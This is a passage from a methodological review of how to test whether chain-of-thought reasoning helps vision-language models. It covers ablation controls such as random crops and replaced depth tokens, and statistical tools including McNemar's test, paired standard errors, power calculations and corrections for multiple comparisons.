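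Researchers also have to account for the last line of a rationale, which often states the answer (e.g. "The answer is 12") and which a model may simply copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examined this problem in studies that corrupt part of a rationale to see which steps matter. It removed the final sentence from rationales for math word problems and, in a separate set of 500 problems, kept the correct steps but replaced the stated answer with a wrong one. It concludes that much of the apparent importance of late steps came from the answer line. Even when a rationale improves accuracy only through that line, it helped earlier, when the model arrived at the answer, and corrupting the line doesn't show how.

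### Controls on image tasks

Several 2026 studies apply such controls to images, though most concern visual additions to the reasoning rather than ordinary written rationales. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) studied models that produce special tokens representing depth before answering which of several marked points in a photo is closest to the camera. The researchers replaced these tokens while keeping their number and position fixed. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they compared continuous tokens (lists of numbers) with discrete tokens (drawn from a fixed set of codes).

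| Depth tokens | Continuous (%) | Discrete (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (separately trained model) | 58.87 | 58.87 |
| The model's own | 68.55 | 71.24 |
| One token repeated throughout | 68.01 | 58.87 |
| Random | 67.20 | 51.34 |
| Correct depth | 67.74 | 80.64 |

Continuous depth tokens gained 9.7 points over the model without depth tokens, and discrete ones gained 12.4. Random continuous tokens kept 8.3 of the 9.7 points, so that gain hardly depended on what the tokens represented. The discrete gain vanished when the tokens were all the same and grew when they were correct, as one would expect if the model used them. Without these replacements, a reader would have credited both gains to reasoning about depth.

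An ablation's result can depend on what replaces the removed content. Replacing CoVT's usual tokens with random numbers cut its accuracy on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench from 76.26% to 21.39%, but random numbers with the same overall distribution as those tokens left it at 74.65%. Most of the first drop came from giving the model input unlike anything it had seen in training, although that test alone would suggest that the tokens' content was essential.

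Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* on six models that can request an enlarged crop of the image while they reason. They compared each model using these crops with the same model answering directly, then replaced the requested crops with crops of the same shape from random places in the image. The table averages their results over five benchmarks with fine visual detail.

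| Model | Gain from cropping over direct answering (points) | Change when crops are random (points) | Questions on V\* that reached the crop limit with random crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Thyme | +4.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | +5.0 | −5.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +1.7 | −29.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.7 | −39.1 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | +9.9 | −56.2 | 84.8 |

Thyme and Pixel Reasoner gained similar amounts from cropping. Random crops removed Pixel Reasoner's gain but not Thyme's, so Thyme's 4.1-point gain must come from something other than what the crops show, perhaps the different system prompt or the longer reply.

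The last three models lost far more accuracy with random crops than they had gained from real ones. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 1.7 points with real crops and lost 29.9 with random ones. These models often detected that a crop did not match their request and requested another until they ran out of attempts. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal. The accuracy lost to a bad input is therefore a poor measure of what a good input contributes, and the same caution applies to false rationales.

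To measure the contribution of a single crop, Wang and colleagues fixed everything the model had written up to that point. They then read off the gap g between the probability of the right option and that of the strongest wrong one:

evidence gain = (g after real crop − g before) − (g after random crop − g before)

For DeepEyes on V\*, the gap widened by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one. The evidence gain, which is the difference between the two, was only 0.053, so most of the model's increase in confidence came from making a crop at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap widened by 0.200 after a real crop and by 0.001 after a random one, so nearly all of the change came from what the crop showed.

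Random replacements can also contain the answer by accident. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests how well models find small details in crowded scenes. GPT-5.4 scored 14.33% without cropping and 23.67% with random crops, which were supposed to be an uninformative control. When the random crops excluded the target, the score fell to 10.33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern.

*Visual Scaffolding* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that content matters. In this method, a model inserts selected pieces of the image into its reasoning. When the researchers replaced these with pieces from elsewhere in the same image, keeping their number and position fixed, accuracy fell from 55.48% to 2.38% on counting and from 59.44% to 2.78% on a path task. With only half the pieces swapped, accuracy on the path task fell by 50.28 points, while the average reply length barely changed (1,655 against 1,697 tokens)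 and unreadable replies rose by only 1.11 points. Length and format therefore cannot explain the fall. The model relies heavily on these pieces, but the swap also supplied wrong information, so the 50-point fall overstates what the correct pieces add.

Osaka and colleagues ran one of the more careful sets of controls among studies of written text. Before a counting question, their model received a full description of the objects, the same description without the colors it needed, or unrelated text with the same number of tokens. Only the full description let the model reason without the image. The other two texts were just as long but did not reliably help, so the information in the text made the difference. The study measured how much the model needed the image, not the gain from CoT. Osaka and colleagues also note that comparing CoT with direct answering does not isolate the effect of reasoning,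 because the two differ in content, length and computation.

### A design that separates the effects

A single experiment can combine these controls. In every condition, the model would run twice, first to produce some text and then to answer, with the same final instruction. Only the intermediate text would vary.

| Text before the answer | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
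| None | |
| Filler as long as the model's own rationale | Extra tokens |
| A rationale for another image and question, of similar length | Ordinary prose in the form of a rationale |
| The model's own rationale without its final answer line | Content about this image and question |
| The model's own rationale in full | The stated answer |

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran three of these five conditions, though without matching the lengths. None of the image studies above includes all five.

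Running every condition with and without the image in the second run would make this a full factorial design with ten combinations. It would show whether a rationale helps by adding to what the model sees or by replacing it, a distinction that the two-by-two tables from ScienceQA and Winoground suggest is important. The filler row needs the most care because the filler has to match the length of each question's rationale.

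## How large a gain must be to stand out from chance

Two prompts rarely get the same score on a benchmark, even when neither is better. The benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different selection would have changed the gap between the scores slightly. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so a second run can change some answers. A gain with CoT is evidence of an effect only if chance alone would rarely produce a gain that large.

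In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies statistics to language model evaluations by treating benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The gain on the sample is an estimate of the gain on the larger set, and we can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

### The standard error of a gain

Let b be the number of items that the model gets right only under the CoT prompt, c the number it gets right only under the direct prompt, and n the number of all items. Then

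gain = (b − c) / n

When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to describe the image first, its score on the Winoground caption task rose from 69.25% to 75.25% of 400 items, or from 277 correct to 301. The number of answers that changed from wrong to right (b) therefore exceeds the number that changed from right to wrong (c) by 24. The two scores don't determine b and c individually. They could be 42 and 18, for a total of 60 changed answers, or 92 and 68, for a total of 160.

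The uncertainty of the gain depends on this total. To see why, give each item a score of +1 if only CoT gets it right, −1 if only direct answering does, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average of these scores. An average varies more from sample to sample when the individual scores are more spread out. Statisticians measure the spread by the variance, which is the average of the squared scores minus the square of their average. Every changed item has a squared score of 1 and every other item has 0, so

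variance = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. It equals the square root of the variance divided by n:

standard error = √(variance / n) = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 60 changed answers, the standard error of the Winoground gain is √(60 − 576/400)/400, or 1.9 points. With 160 it is 3.1 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gain. If researchers drew many samples of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gain. For Winoground, the interval is 2.3 to 9.7 points if 60 answers changed and −0.2 to 12.2 points if 160 did. The second interval includes zero, so the data would be compatible with no effect.

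Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used the same formula to compare text models before and after extra training, on 100 questions per language. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 6 points in Amharic, with six answers changed, all for the better, and an interval of 1.3 to 10.7 points. Qwen3-4B gained 7 points in Maltese, with 14 answers changed for the better and 7 for the worse, and an interval of −1.9 to 15.9 points. The Maltese gain is larger, but it is weaker evidence of improvement because its interval includes zero.

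### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares b with c directly. If neither prompt is better, each changed answer is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed, and that probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. With many changed answers, they can use the approximation

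z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the result is significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Changed answers on Winoground (of 400) | b | c | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.7 to 8.3 | 4.90 | below 0.001 |
| 60 | 42 | 18 | 1.9 | 2.3 to 9.7 | 3.10 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 52 | 28 | 2.2 | 1.7 to 10.3 | 2.68 | 0.007 |
| 160 | 92 | 68 | 3.1 | −0.2 to 12.2 | 1.90 | 0.058 |

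The gain is 6 points in every row. It is convincing if 60 answers changed and borderline if 160 did.

When few answers changed, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) had models transcribe 24 diagrams of grids. One way of presenting the diagrams gave 8 more exact transcriptions than another, with none lost. The p-value is the chance that eight fair coins all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078. In a rerun with less random word choice, 8 transcriptions improved and 2 got worse, which gives a p-value of 0.109, so a difference of 25 percentage points was not significant. At least six answers have to change for a result to reach the 5% level, and if exactly six change, they must all change in the same direction. Five changes in the same direction give 0.0625.

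Software differs on when to switch to the exact version. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) recommends it when fewer than 10 answers change, while *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, sets the limit at 25. A computer can do the exact calculation for any benchmark, so there is little reason to use the approximation. The choice rarely matters unless the p-value is close to 5%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports two text models separated by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 from the approximation and 0.054 from the exact test, a difference too small to justify opposite conclusions.

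When a paper doesn't report how many answers improved and how many got worse, a reader can sometimes work out both counts from the p-value. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) report that a text model gained 10 points on 150 questions after training, with an exact p-value of 0.008. A net gain of 15 answers gives that p-value only if 22 answers improved and 7 got worse, which means 29 answers (19%) changed. In another run of the same comparison, the gain was 8 points and was not significant.

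### Why two separate error bars are not enough

Many papers that report uncertainty attach an error bar to each score. The standard error of a single accuracy p on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for the Winoground scores is 2.3 points at 69.25% and 2.2 points at 75.25%. The 95% intervals, roughly 65% to 74% and 71% to 80%, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the two prompts are tied.

To compare two scores from separate sets of questions, statisticians combine the two standard errors:

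unpaired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For Winoground, the unpaired formula gives a standard error of 3.2 points, about the same as if 160 answers had changed. The two figures agree because the unpaired formula assumes that GPT-4V's successes under the two prompts are unrelated. Under that assumption, the expected number of changed answers is 400 × (0.6925 × 0.2475 + 0.7525 × 0.3075), or about 161.

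Two prompts for the same model have a lot in common, since an easy question is usually easy under both. Pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. Miller writes the paired standard error with the correlation r between the two sets of item scores:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With r = 0.5, the Winoground standard error falls from 3.2 points to 2.2, which matches the row with 80 changed answers in the table. In a hypothetical example from Miller, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 maths questions. The standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point without pairing and 0.7 with it. Pairing requires no extra data, since the researchers have already tested both prompts on the same questions.

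Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. Kotawala compared pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needs a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but this seems to be a mistake, because Miller's formula subtracts the covariance between the two models. The saving applies when the comparison is with a formula that omits the covariance.

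### How many answers change in practice

Readers most need to know the share of answers that change, d = (b + c)/n, but most papers omit it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variance of paired differences for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On many benchmarks, this variance is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single score. Two models that are each right about 70% of the time would then differ on roughly 21% of questions. Miller's formula gives the same result with r = 0.5.

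Wang compared models, not prompts, so the rule may not apply here. Two prompts for one model share the same weights, which should make their answers more alike, but a CoT prompt changes the whole reply. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* provides one of the few published counts of how many answers a prompt corrects and how many it makes wrong. Qwen3.5 answered 2,500 chart questions directly, then again with a prompt that asked it to draft the visual evidence and calculations before answering. The draft corrected 131 wrong answers and turned 513 right ones wrong. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points (95% interval 13.4 to 17.2), and 25.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Wang's rule predicts 12% to 20%, depending on which prompt's accuracy is used.

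In another setup from the same paper, a judge compared the direct answer with the drafted one and chose between them. It corrected 108 answers and spoiled 64, a gain of 1.76 points with an interval of 0.7 to 2.8. Because the judge kept most of the direct answers, only 6.9% changed. If as many had changed as with the draft alone, the interval for the same gain would have been −0.2 to 3.7, which includes zero.

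In Schmalfuss and colleagues' study of rewording, described earlier, lengthening the question changed a similar share of answers, about 18 or 19 of every 100. When a paper gives no counts, 20% is therefore a reasonable guess, though the share could easily be 10% or 30% in a particular case.

### Reading papers that give only two accuracies

Most papers on CoT with images don't report b or c. The two accuracies and the number of items still limit b + c, the number of answers that changed between right and wrong. The minimum is the net change, b − c, if every answer changed in the same direction. The maximum is the number of wrong answers under one prompt plus the number under the other, if no item is wrong under both. The net change is significant at the 5% level if b + c is below ((b − c)/1.96)².

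| Comparison | Items | Correct, before → after | Fewest and most answers that can have changed | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground captions, GPT-4V, description first | 400 | 277 → 301 | 24 to 222 | if fewer than about 150 changed (37%) |
| Winoground images, GPT-4V, description first | 400 | 185 → 275 | 90 to 340 | always |
| Winoground captions, GPT-4V, analysis added to a description | 400 | 318 → 320 | 2 to 162 | never |
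| Winoground, Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning switched on | 400 | 298 → 320 | 22 to 182 | if fewer than about 126 changed (31%) |
| ScienceQA, GPT-3, explanations in the examples | 4,241 | 3,137 → 3,188 | 51 to 2,157 | if fewer than about 677 changed (16%) |
| ScienceQA, small trained model, rationale and second model | 4,241 | 3,504 → 3,618 | 114 to 1,360 | always |
| ScienceQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CoT prompt | 4,241 | 3,425 → 3,191 | 234 to 1,866 | always |

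The 6-point gain on Winoground captions is probably real. If 20% of the answers changed between prompts, or 80 answers, the p-value is 0.007. The gain would be doubtful only if the two prompts agreed about as little as unrelated ones. There is some reason to expect more changes than usual, because a slip on either of an item's two images is enough to change its result. If 26% changed, as in the chart study, the p-value would still be about 0.02. The gain of 90 items on the image task is too large to be due to chance, however the changes were distributed.

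Wu and colleagues measured a rise from 79.50% to 80.00% when GPT-4V analyzed the two captions before choosing. This is a net change of two items out of 400, which is not significant for any values of b and c. The result is also poor evidence that the analysis has no effect. If 60 answers changed, the interval runs from −3.3 to 4.3 points, so a gain of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

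The row for Qwen3.5-27B comes from *DEPICT* (2026), a method for scoring how well pictures match texts. Its Winoground score rose from 74.5% to 80.0% when the model used reasoning to answer questions about the picture. At a 20% share the p-value is about 0.014, so this gain is also fairly convincing, although it comes from the best of several settings the researchers tried.

ScienceQA has ten times as many items, and the 1.20-point gain that Lu and colleagues credited to CoT amounts to 51 of them. The confidence interval for this gain is 0.3 to 2.2 points if 10% of the answers changed, and −0.1 to 2.5 if 20% did. Wang's rule estimates that 19% change at this accuracy, which would put the p-value at 0.07. A reader therefore can't tell whether the gain is more than chance. Detecting a true gain of 1.2 points reliably would have taken about 10,000 items.

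Zhang and colleagues' gain of 2.69 points on the same benchmark passes the test no matter how many answers changed. But the test accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. Their two procedures also used separately trained models, and retraining the same model can shift the score too.

The last row of the table shows that a significant difference can still have an unclear cause. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.76% when it answered ScienceQA questions directly and 75.24% when it wrote out its reasoning. Chance cannot explain a loss of 234 items. But the scoring program found no answer in 215 of the CoT replies and counted them as wrong. Among the replies it could read, 79.3% were correct, only 1.5 points below the direct score. This comparison is rough, because the unreadable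 replies may have come from harder questions, but it suggests that most of the loss came from the format of the replies.

In another condition, Li and colleagues added "Let me think step by step" to the question but read the answer from the next token, before the model could write any reasoning. Accuracy fell to 45.48%. This 35-point loss is as statistically significant as any in this literature, but it comes from a scoring mistake that some evaluators make.

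*Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, a 2026 study of questions about videos, found that the scoring program can change the sign of a result. With CoT, a 7-billion-parameter model lost between 5.5 and 5.9 points, depending on the scoring rule and which replies were counted, and every 90% interval was below zero. But a 32-billion-parameter model lost 2.01 points under a permissive scoring program and gained 3.05 under a strict one. A confidence interval from either program would reflect only chance variation in which videos were chosen, not the effect of the scoring program. The paper's results by type of question rest on 25 to 33 items each. If 20% of answers change, the interval for 30 items extends about 16 points on either side of the estimate, so those results can show only very large effects.

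### One model on a 200-item task

Jin and colleagues used 200 items for most of their twelve tasks. If 20% of a model's answers (40 answers) change between prompts, the standard error of the measured gain is √40/200, or 3.2 points. The 95% interval then extends about 6 points on either side of the gain. It extends 4.4 points if 10% of answers change and 7.6 points if 30% do.

On such a task, a gain of 3 points could mean that 23 answers went from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 43% of the time. With 40 changed answers, the smallest gain that passes the exact test is 7 points, or 27 answers corrected and 13 made wrong. The average gains of 3 to 6 points that Jin and colleagues report are more precise than a single model's result because they combine 14 models, but how much more precise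 depends on how far the models succeed and fail on the same items.

Small samples also exaggerate the gains that reach significance. Suppose CoT truly adds 3 points on a task of this kind and 20% of answers change. A study with 200 items would find a significant gain only about one time in six, and the measured gain would then be at least 6 points, twice the true value. If papers are more likely to highlight significant results, the gains in their abstracts will tend to be too large even when every calculation is correct.

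### How many items a study needs

The probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, is its power. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A result is significant when the measured gain is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gain varies around the true gain, and it lies no more than 0.84 standard errors below it 80% of the time. The true gain therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

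gain ≥ 2.80 × √(d/n)

This leaves out the small (b − c)² term in the standard error. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × d / gain²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. The omitted term would lower the answer by only about eight items. For a gain of 3 points and a 20% share, n is 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.03², or about 1,750 items. For a gain of 1 point it is 15,700, because a gain one third as large needs nine times as many items.

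| True gain | 10% of answers change | 20% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 | 23,550 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,925 | 5,890 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,750 | 2,620 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 240 |

Solving the formula for the gain gives the smallest gain that an existing benchmark can detect with 80% power. The next table assumes that 20% of answers change.

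| Benchmark | Items | 95% interval extends (points) | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 191 | ±6.3 | 9.1 |
| One task from Jin and colleagues | 200 | ±6.2 | 8.9 |
| Winoground | 400 | ±4.4 | 6.3 |
| *VidNum* | 1,167 | ±2.6 | 3.7 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | ±2.3 | 3.2 |
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | ±1.3 | 1.9 |
| 3DSRBench | about 5,200 | ±1.2 | 1.7 |

Most average effects of CoT on perception tasks in this literature are between 1 and 5 points. Testing one model on one benchmark of a few hundred items is unlikely to detect effects that small. The larger benchmarks can detect them, which is one reason to trust a loss on 3DSRBench more than an equally large loss on V\*Bench.

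Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions, and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. That is too few for most studies of CoT, because the calculation applies when researchers read the probability of the right answer directly from the model, which gives each item a score between 0 and 1 with no randomness. A model that writes a rationale first gives one answer per run, which is either right or wrong. Under Miller's assumptions about such answers, the variance rises from 1/9 to 4/9 and the number of questions to about 3,900. Those assumptions imply that 44% of answers change, which is more than in any of the measured cases above, so the 1,750 questions needed if 20% change are a better guide for comparing two prompts on one model.

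The gain in the formula should be the smallest one worth knowing about, which researchers choose before the study. Plugging in the gain they measured only restates the p-value. Online calculators can also lead to the wrong number. Kotawala tried five on a comparison of 65% with 60% and a correlation of 0.3, for which the correct number is 1,028 questions. Three of them lead to 515 if the user takes the number for one group of an unpaired study and multiplies it by 1 − r, which looks like the natural correction for pairing. A study with 515 questions would have far less than the intended 80% power.

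### Software and published counts

The *evalci* library, which Chandrahas released in July 2026, makes these tests easy to run. It takes a table with one row for each item and model, and returns the gain, a 95% interval, a p-value and the number of items in a single line. By default it can run a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of the items' differences at random and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed gain. When answers are simply right or wrong, unchanged items have no sign to reverse, so the test is equivalent to tossing a coin for each changed answer. The library's quick formula for sample size treats the two sets of answers as independent. For a rise from 70% to 73%, such a formula gives about 3,550 items, twice as many as a paired study needs if 20% of items change between right and wrong. The library also has a slower simulation that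 accounts for the overlap between the two sets.

Chandrahas used the library to reanalyze the scores of nine text models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant: 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. The analysis corrects for all 36 possible comparisons between the nine models. Without that correction, all three gaps would have been significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.03. The source had published only total scores, so Chandrahas had to use a less sensitive unpaired test. A paired test might have separated some of these models, and it would have needed only b and c for each pair.

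## Many comparisons, shared items and repeated runs

The tests in the previous section apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. Most papers on CoT report a table of differences, often for several models on the same questions and sometimes for the best of several prompts. Each of these practices can make chance results look like real effects.

### False alarms in a large table

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in about one of every twenty comparisons where there is no real effect. Jin and colleagues compared the direct and CoT prompts for 14 models on 12 tasks, which makes 168 comparisons. If CoT had no effect, about eight (168 × 0.05 = 8.4) would still be significant, roughly four as gains and four as losses.

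Two corrections are common. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit, and only the results before that one count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It compares the p-value at rank i of m with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. The table applies both methods to six invented p-values.

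| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Passes Holm | False-discovery limit | Passes false discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | yes | 0.0083 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | no | 0.0167 | yes |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.0125 | no | 0.0250 | yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0167 | no | 0.0333 | yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0250 | no | 0.0417 | no |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.0500 | no | 0.0500 | no |

Without a correction, five of the six comparisons would count as significant. Holm's method suits the one or two claims a paper rests on, while controlling the false discovery rate suits a large exploratory table, where a few false positives do little harm.

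With 168 comparisons, Holm's limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0003. On a 200-item task where 40 answers change between prompts, a model would need a gain of 12 points (32 answers corrected and 8 spoiled) to meet this limit, compared with 7 points for a single test.

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. In the MMLU ranking that Chandrahas reanalyzed, the three gaps that failed the test differ in size but have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because under Holm's method an adjusted value cannot be lower than the one ranked before it. Adjusted p-values therefore show whether a result passes but are a poor guide to which result is stronger. The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they left out of the paper.

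Attia and colleagues report enough detail for a reader to correct for multiple comparisons. They trained four text models on five kinds of data and tested them on three benchmarks, giving 15 effects, each averaged over the models. Only one had a confidence interval that excluded zero: training on poetry raised accuracy on idioms by 2.33 points (0.39 to 4.28, p = 0.021). If none of the training had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false positive. The idiom result does not pass Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of 15 p-values to be at most 0.0033, so the gain is promising but weak evidence by itself.

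### Choosing the best prompt

Suppose researchers try five CoT prompts on a benchmark and report the one with the highest score. Even if all five are equally good, one will do best on these particular questions by luck, and its score will overstate its true accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

If any two prompts give different answers on a share d of n items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(d/n). Each prompt contributes half the variance, so its own chance error is √(d/2n). The highest of five independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.16 standard errors above zero, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. The table assumes that d is 20%. Its last column gives the chance that the highest-scoring prompt shows a significant gain over an equally accurate direct prompt.

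| CoT prompts tried | Inflation with 200 items (points) | With 400 items | With 1,000 items | Chance of a false significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 14% |

On a few hundred items, choosing the best of five or ten prompts can therefore create a gain as large as many of those reported for CoT with images, but not a very large one. Choosing the best of 61 equally good prompts, the number that Ismithdeen and colleagues tried, would inflate accuracy by only about 1.9 points on the 1,500 items of MMStar. The gaps of ten points or more that they found between wordings are therefore real.

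*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of calculation on language models with rewritten prompts. The researchers chose the best rewrite on 8 to 256 items, then measured its advantage on a separate set of 600. Across nine settings, the advantage shrank about as much as the noise model predicted. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that prompt rankings change substantially between runs, particularly when there are few questions.

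The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that this separation is needed even though the model learns nothing from the first set, because the bias comes from the researchers' choice of prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes SIREN, which repeatedly splits the items in this way and resamples them to estimate the uncertainty. Its estimates were off by less than 0.1 points at all four search budgets tested.

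Tuning only the CoT prompt also biases the comparison toward CoT. Choosing the best of five direct prompts as well would cancel most of this bias on average, although choosing prompts on held-out items is cleaner.

### Fourteen models on the same questions

Jin and colleagues report an average gain for each task, which for most tasks combines 14 models that answered the same 200 questions. The resulting 2,800 pairs of replies are not independent, because a sample that happens to contain many questions that suit CoT will raise the gain for several models at once.

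The overlap between models can be expressed as a correlation ρ. It is 0 if the questions on which CoT helps one model reveal nothing about where it helps another, and 1 if CoT changes the same answers in every model. For M models and n items,

standard error of the average gain = √( (d/n) × (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

With 14 models, 200 items and 20% of answers changing, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Standard error (points) | 95% interval extends (points) | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
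|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | ±1.7 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | ±2.5 | 1,220 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | ±3.7 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | ±4.5 | 370 |
| 1 | 3.2 | ±6.2 | 200 |

The average gain of 6.1 points in mathematics is significant unless ρ is close to 1, and the loss of 4.8 points in counting is significant up to a ρ of about 0.5. The gain of 2.9 points in science and the loss of 3.3 points on knowledge questions are significant when ρ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.3.

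Jin and colleagues do not report ρ. It is probably well below the correlation between the models' accuracies, because subtracting the direct score removes most of what makes a question hard for every model. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway models' judgments, differences between questions accounted for 6.6% of the variance and differences between models for 2.6%. If CoT gains behave similarly, ρ is a little under 0.1 and all four averages above are significant, but this is a guess based on a different effect.

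Questions can also overlap within a benchmark. For example, several questions about the same image form a cluster. Miller gives a standard error that allows for clusters. To calculate it, one subtracts the average score difference between the prompts from each item's difference, adds the results within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n, the number of items. When the differences within a cluster tend to go the same way, the standard error is larger because they are added before squaring. Several models' answers to one question can also form a cluster. If CoT corrects six of those answers and makes one wrong, and the average gain is zero, the question contributes (6 − 1)² = 25 to the sum of squares. If the answers were independent, the seven changes would contribute only 7.

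Miller measured how much clustering changes the standard error on three text benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large with clustering as without (1.34 against 0.44 points). It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test. Two of the thirteen spatial benchmarks that Kancheti and colleagues used have a similar overlap because they use circular evaluation, which repeats each question with the options in a different order. The repetitions of a question belong in one cluster.

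A bootstrap accounts for clusters without a formula. For the 14 models, it draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps every model's replies to each drawn question under both prompts. It then recomputes the average gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed gains form the confidence interval. If questions share images, the bootstrap draws images instead and keeps all the questions about each one.

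A mixed-effects model does the same job by estimating each source of variation:

score = average + effect of CoT + question + model + question's own response to CoT + model's own response to CoT + chance

The two response terms are easy to omit, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that CoT helps equally on every question and for every model, and the interval for its effect will usually be too narrow. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a mixed-effects model reproduces Miller's formulas for two language models and extends them to many. The paper includes its first attempt, which had the wrong terms, as a warning.

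The terms for models matter when the claim is about models in general. Jin and colleagues' fourteen ordinary models come from only five developers, and four are from the Qwen family, so they are weaker evidence about an unrelated model than their number suggests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing statistical claims on the sample of questions rather than on the few models tested.

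*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) applied a mixed-effects model to multimodal models answering multiple-choice questions about images. After adjusting for differences between models and datasets, labeling the options with uppercase instead of lowercase letters raised accuracy by 6 points, and using numbers raised it by 5. Putting double brackets around the labels lowered it by 6. These effects are as large as most CoT effects in the literature, so even a well-estimated CoT gain is hard to interpret if the prompts with and without CoT format the options differently.

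### Repeated runs and new questions

Some papers run each condition several times and print the spread between runs as an error bar. Wang separates two kinds of noise that such error bars can confuse:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs on the same question

Repeated runs on a fixed benchmark show only how much the result varies from run to run, not how much it would change with different questions. Readers need to know the latter before applying the result to new images.

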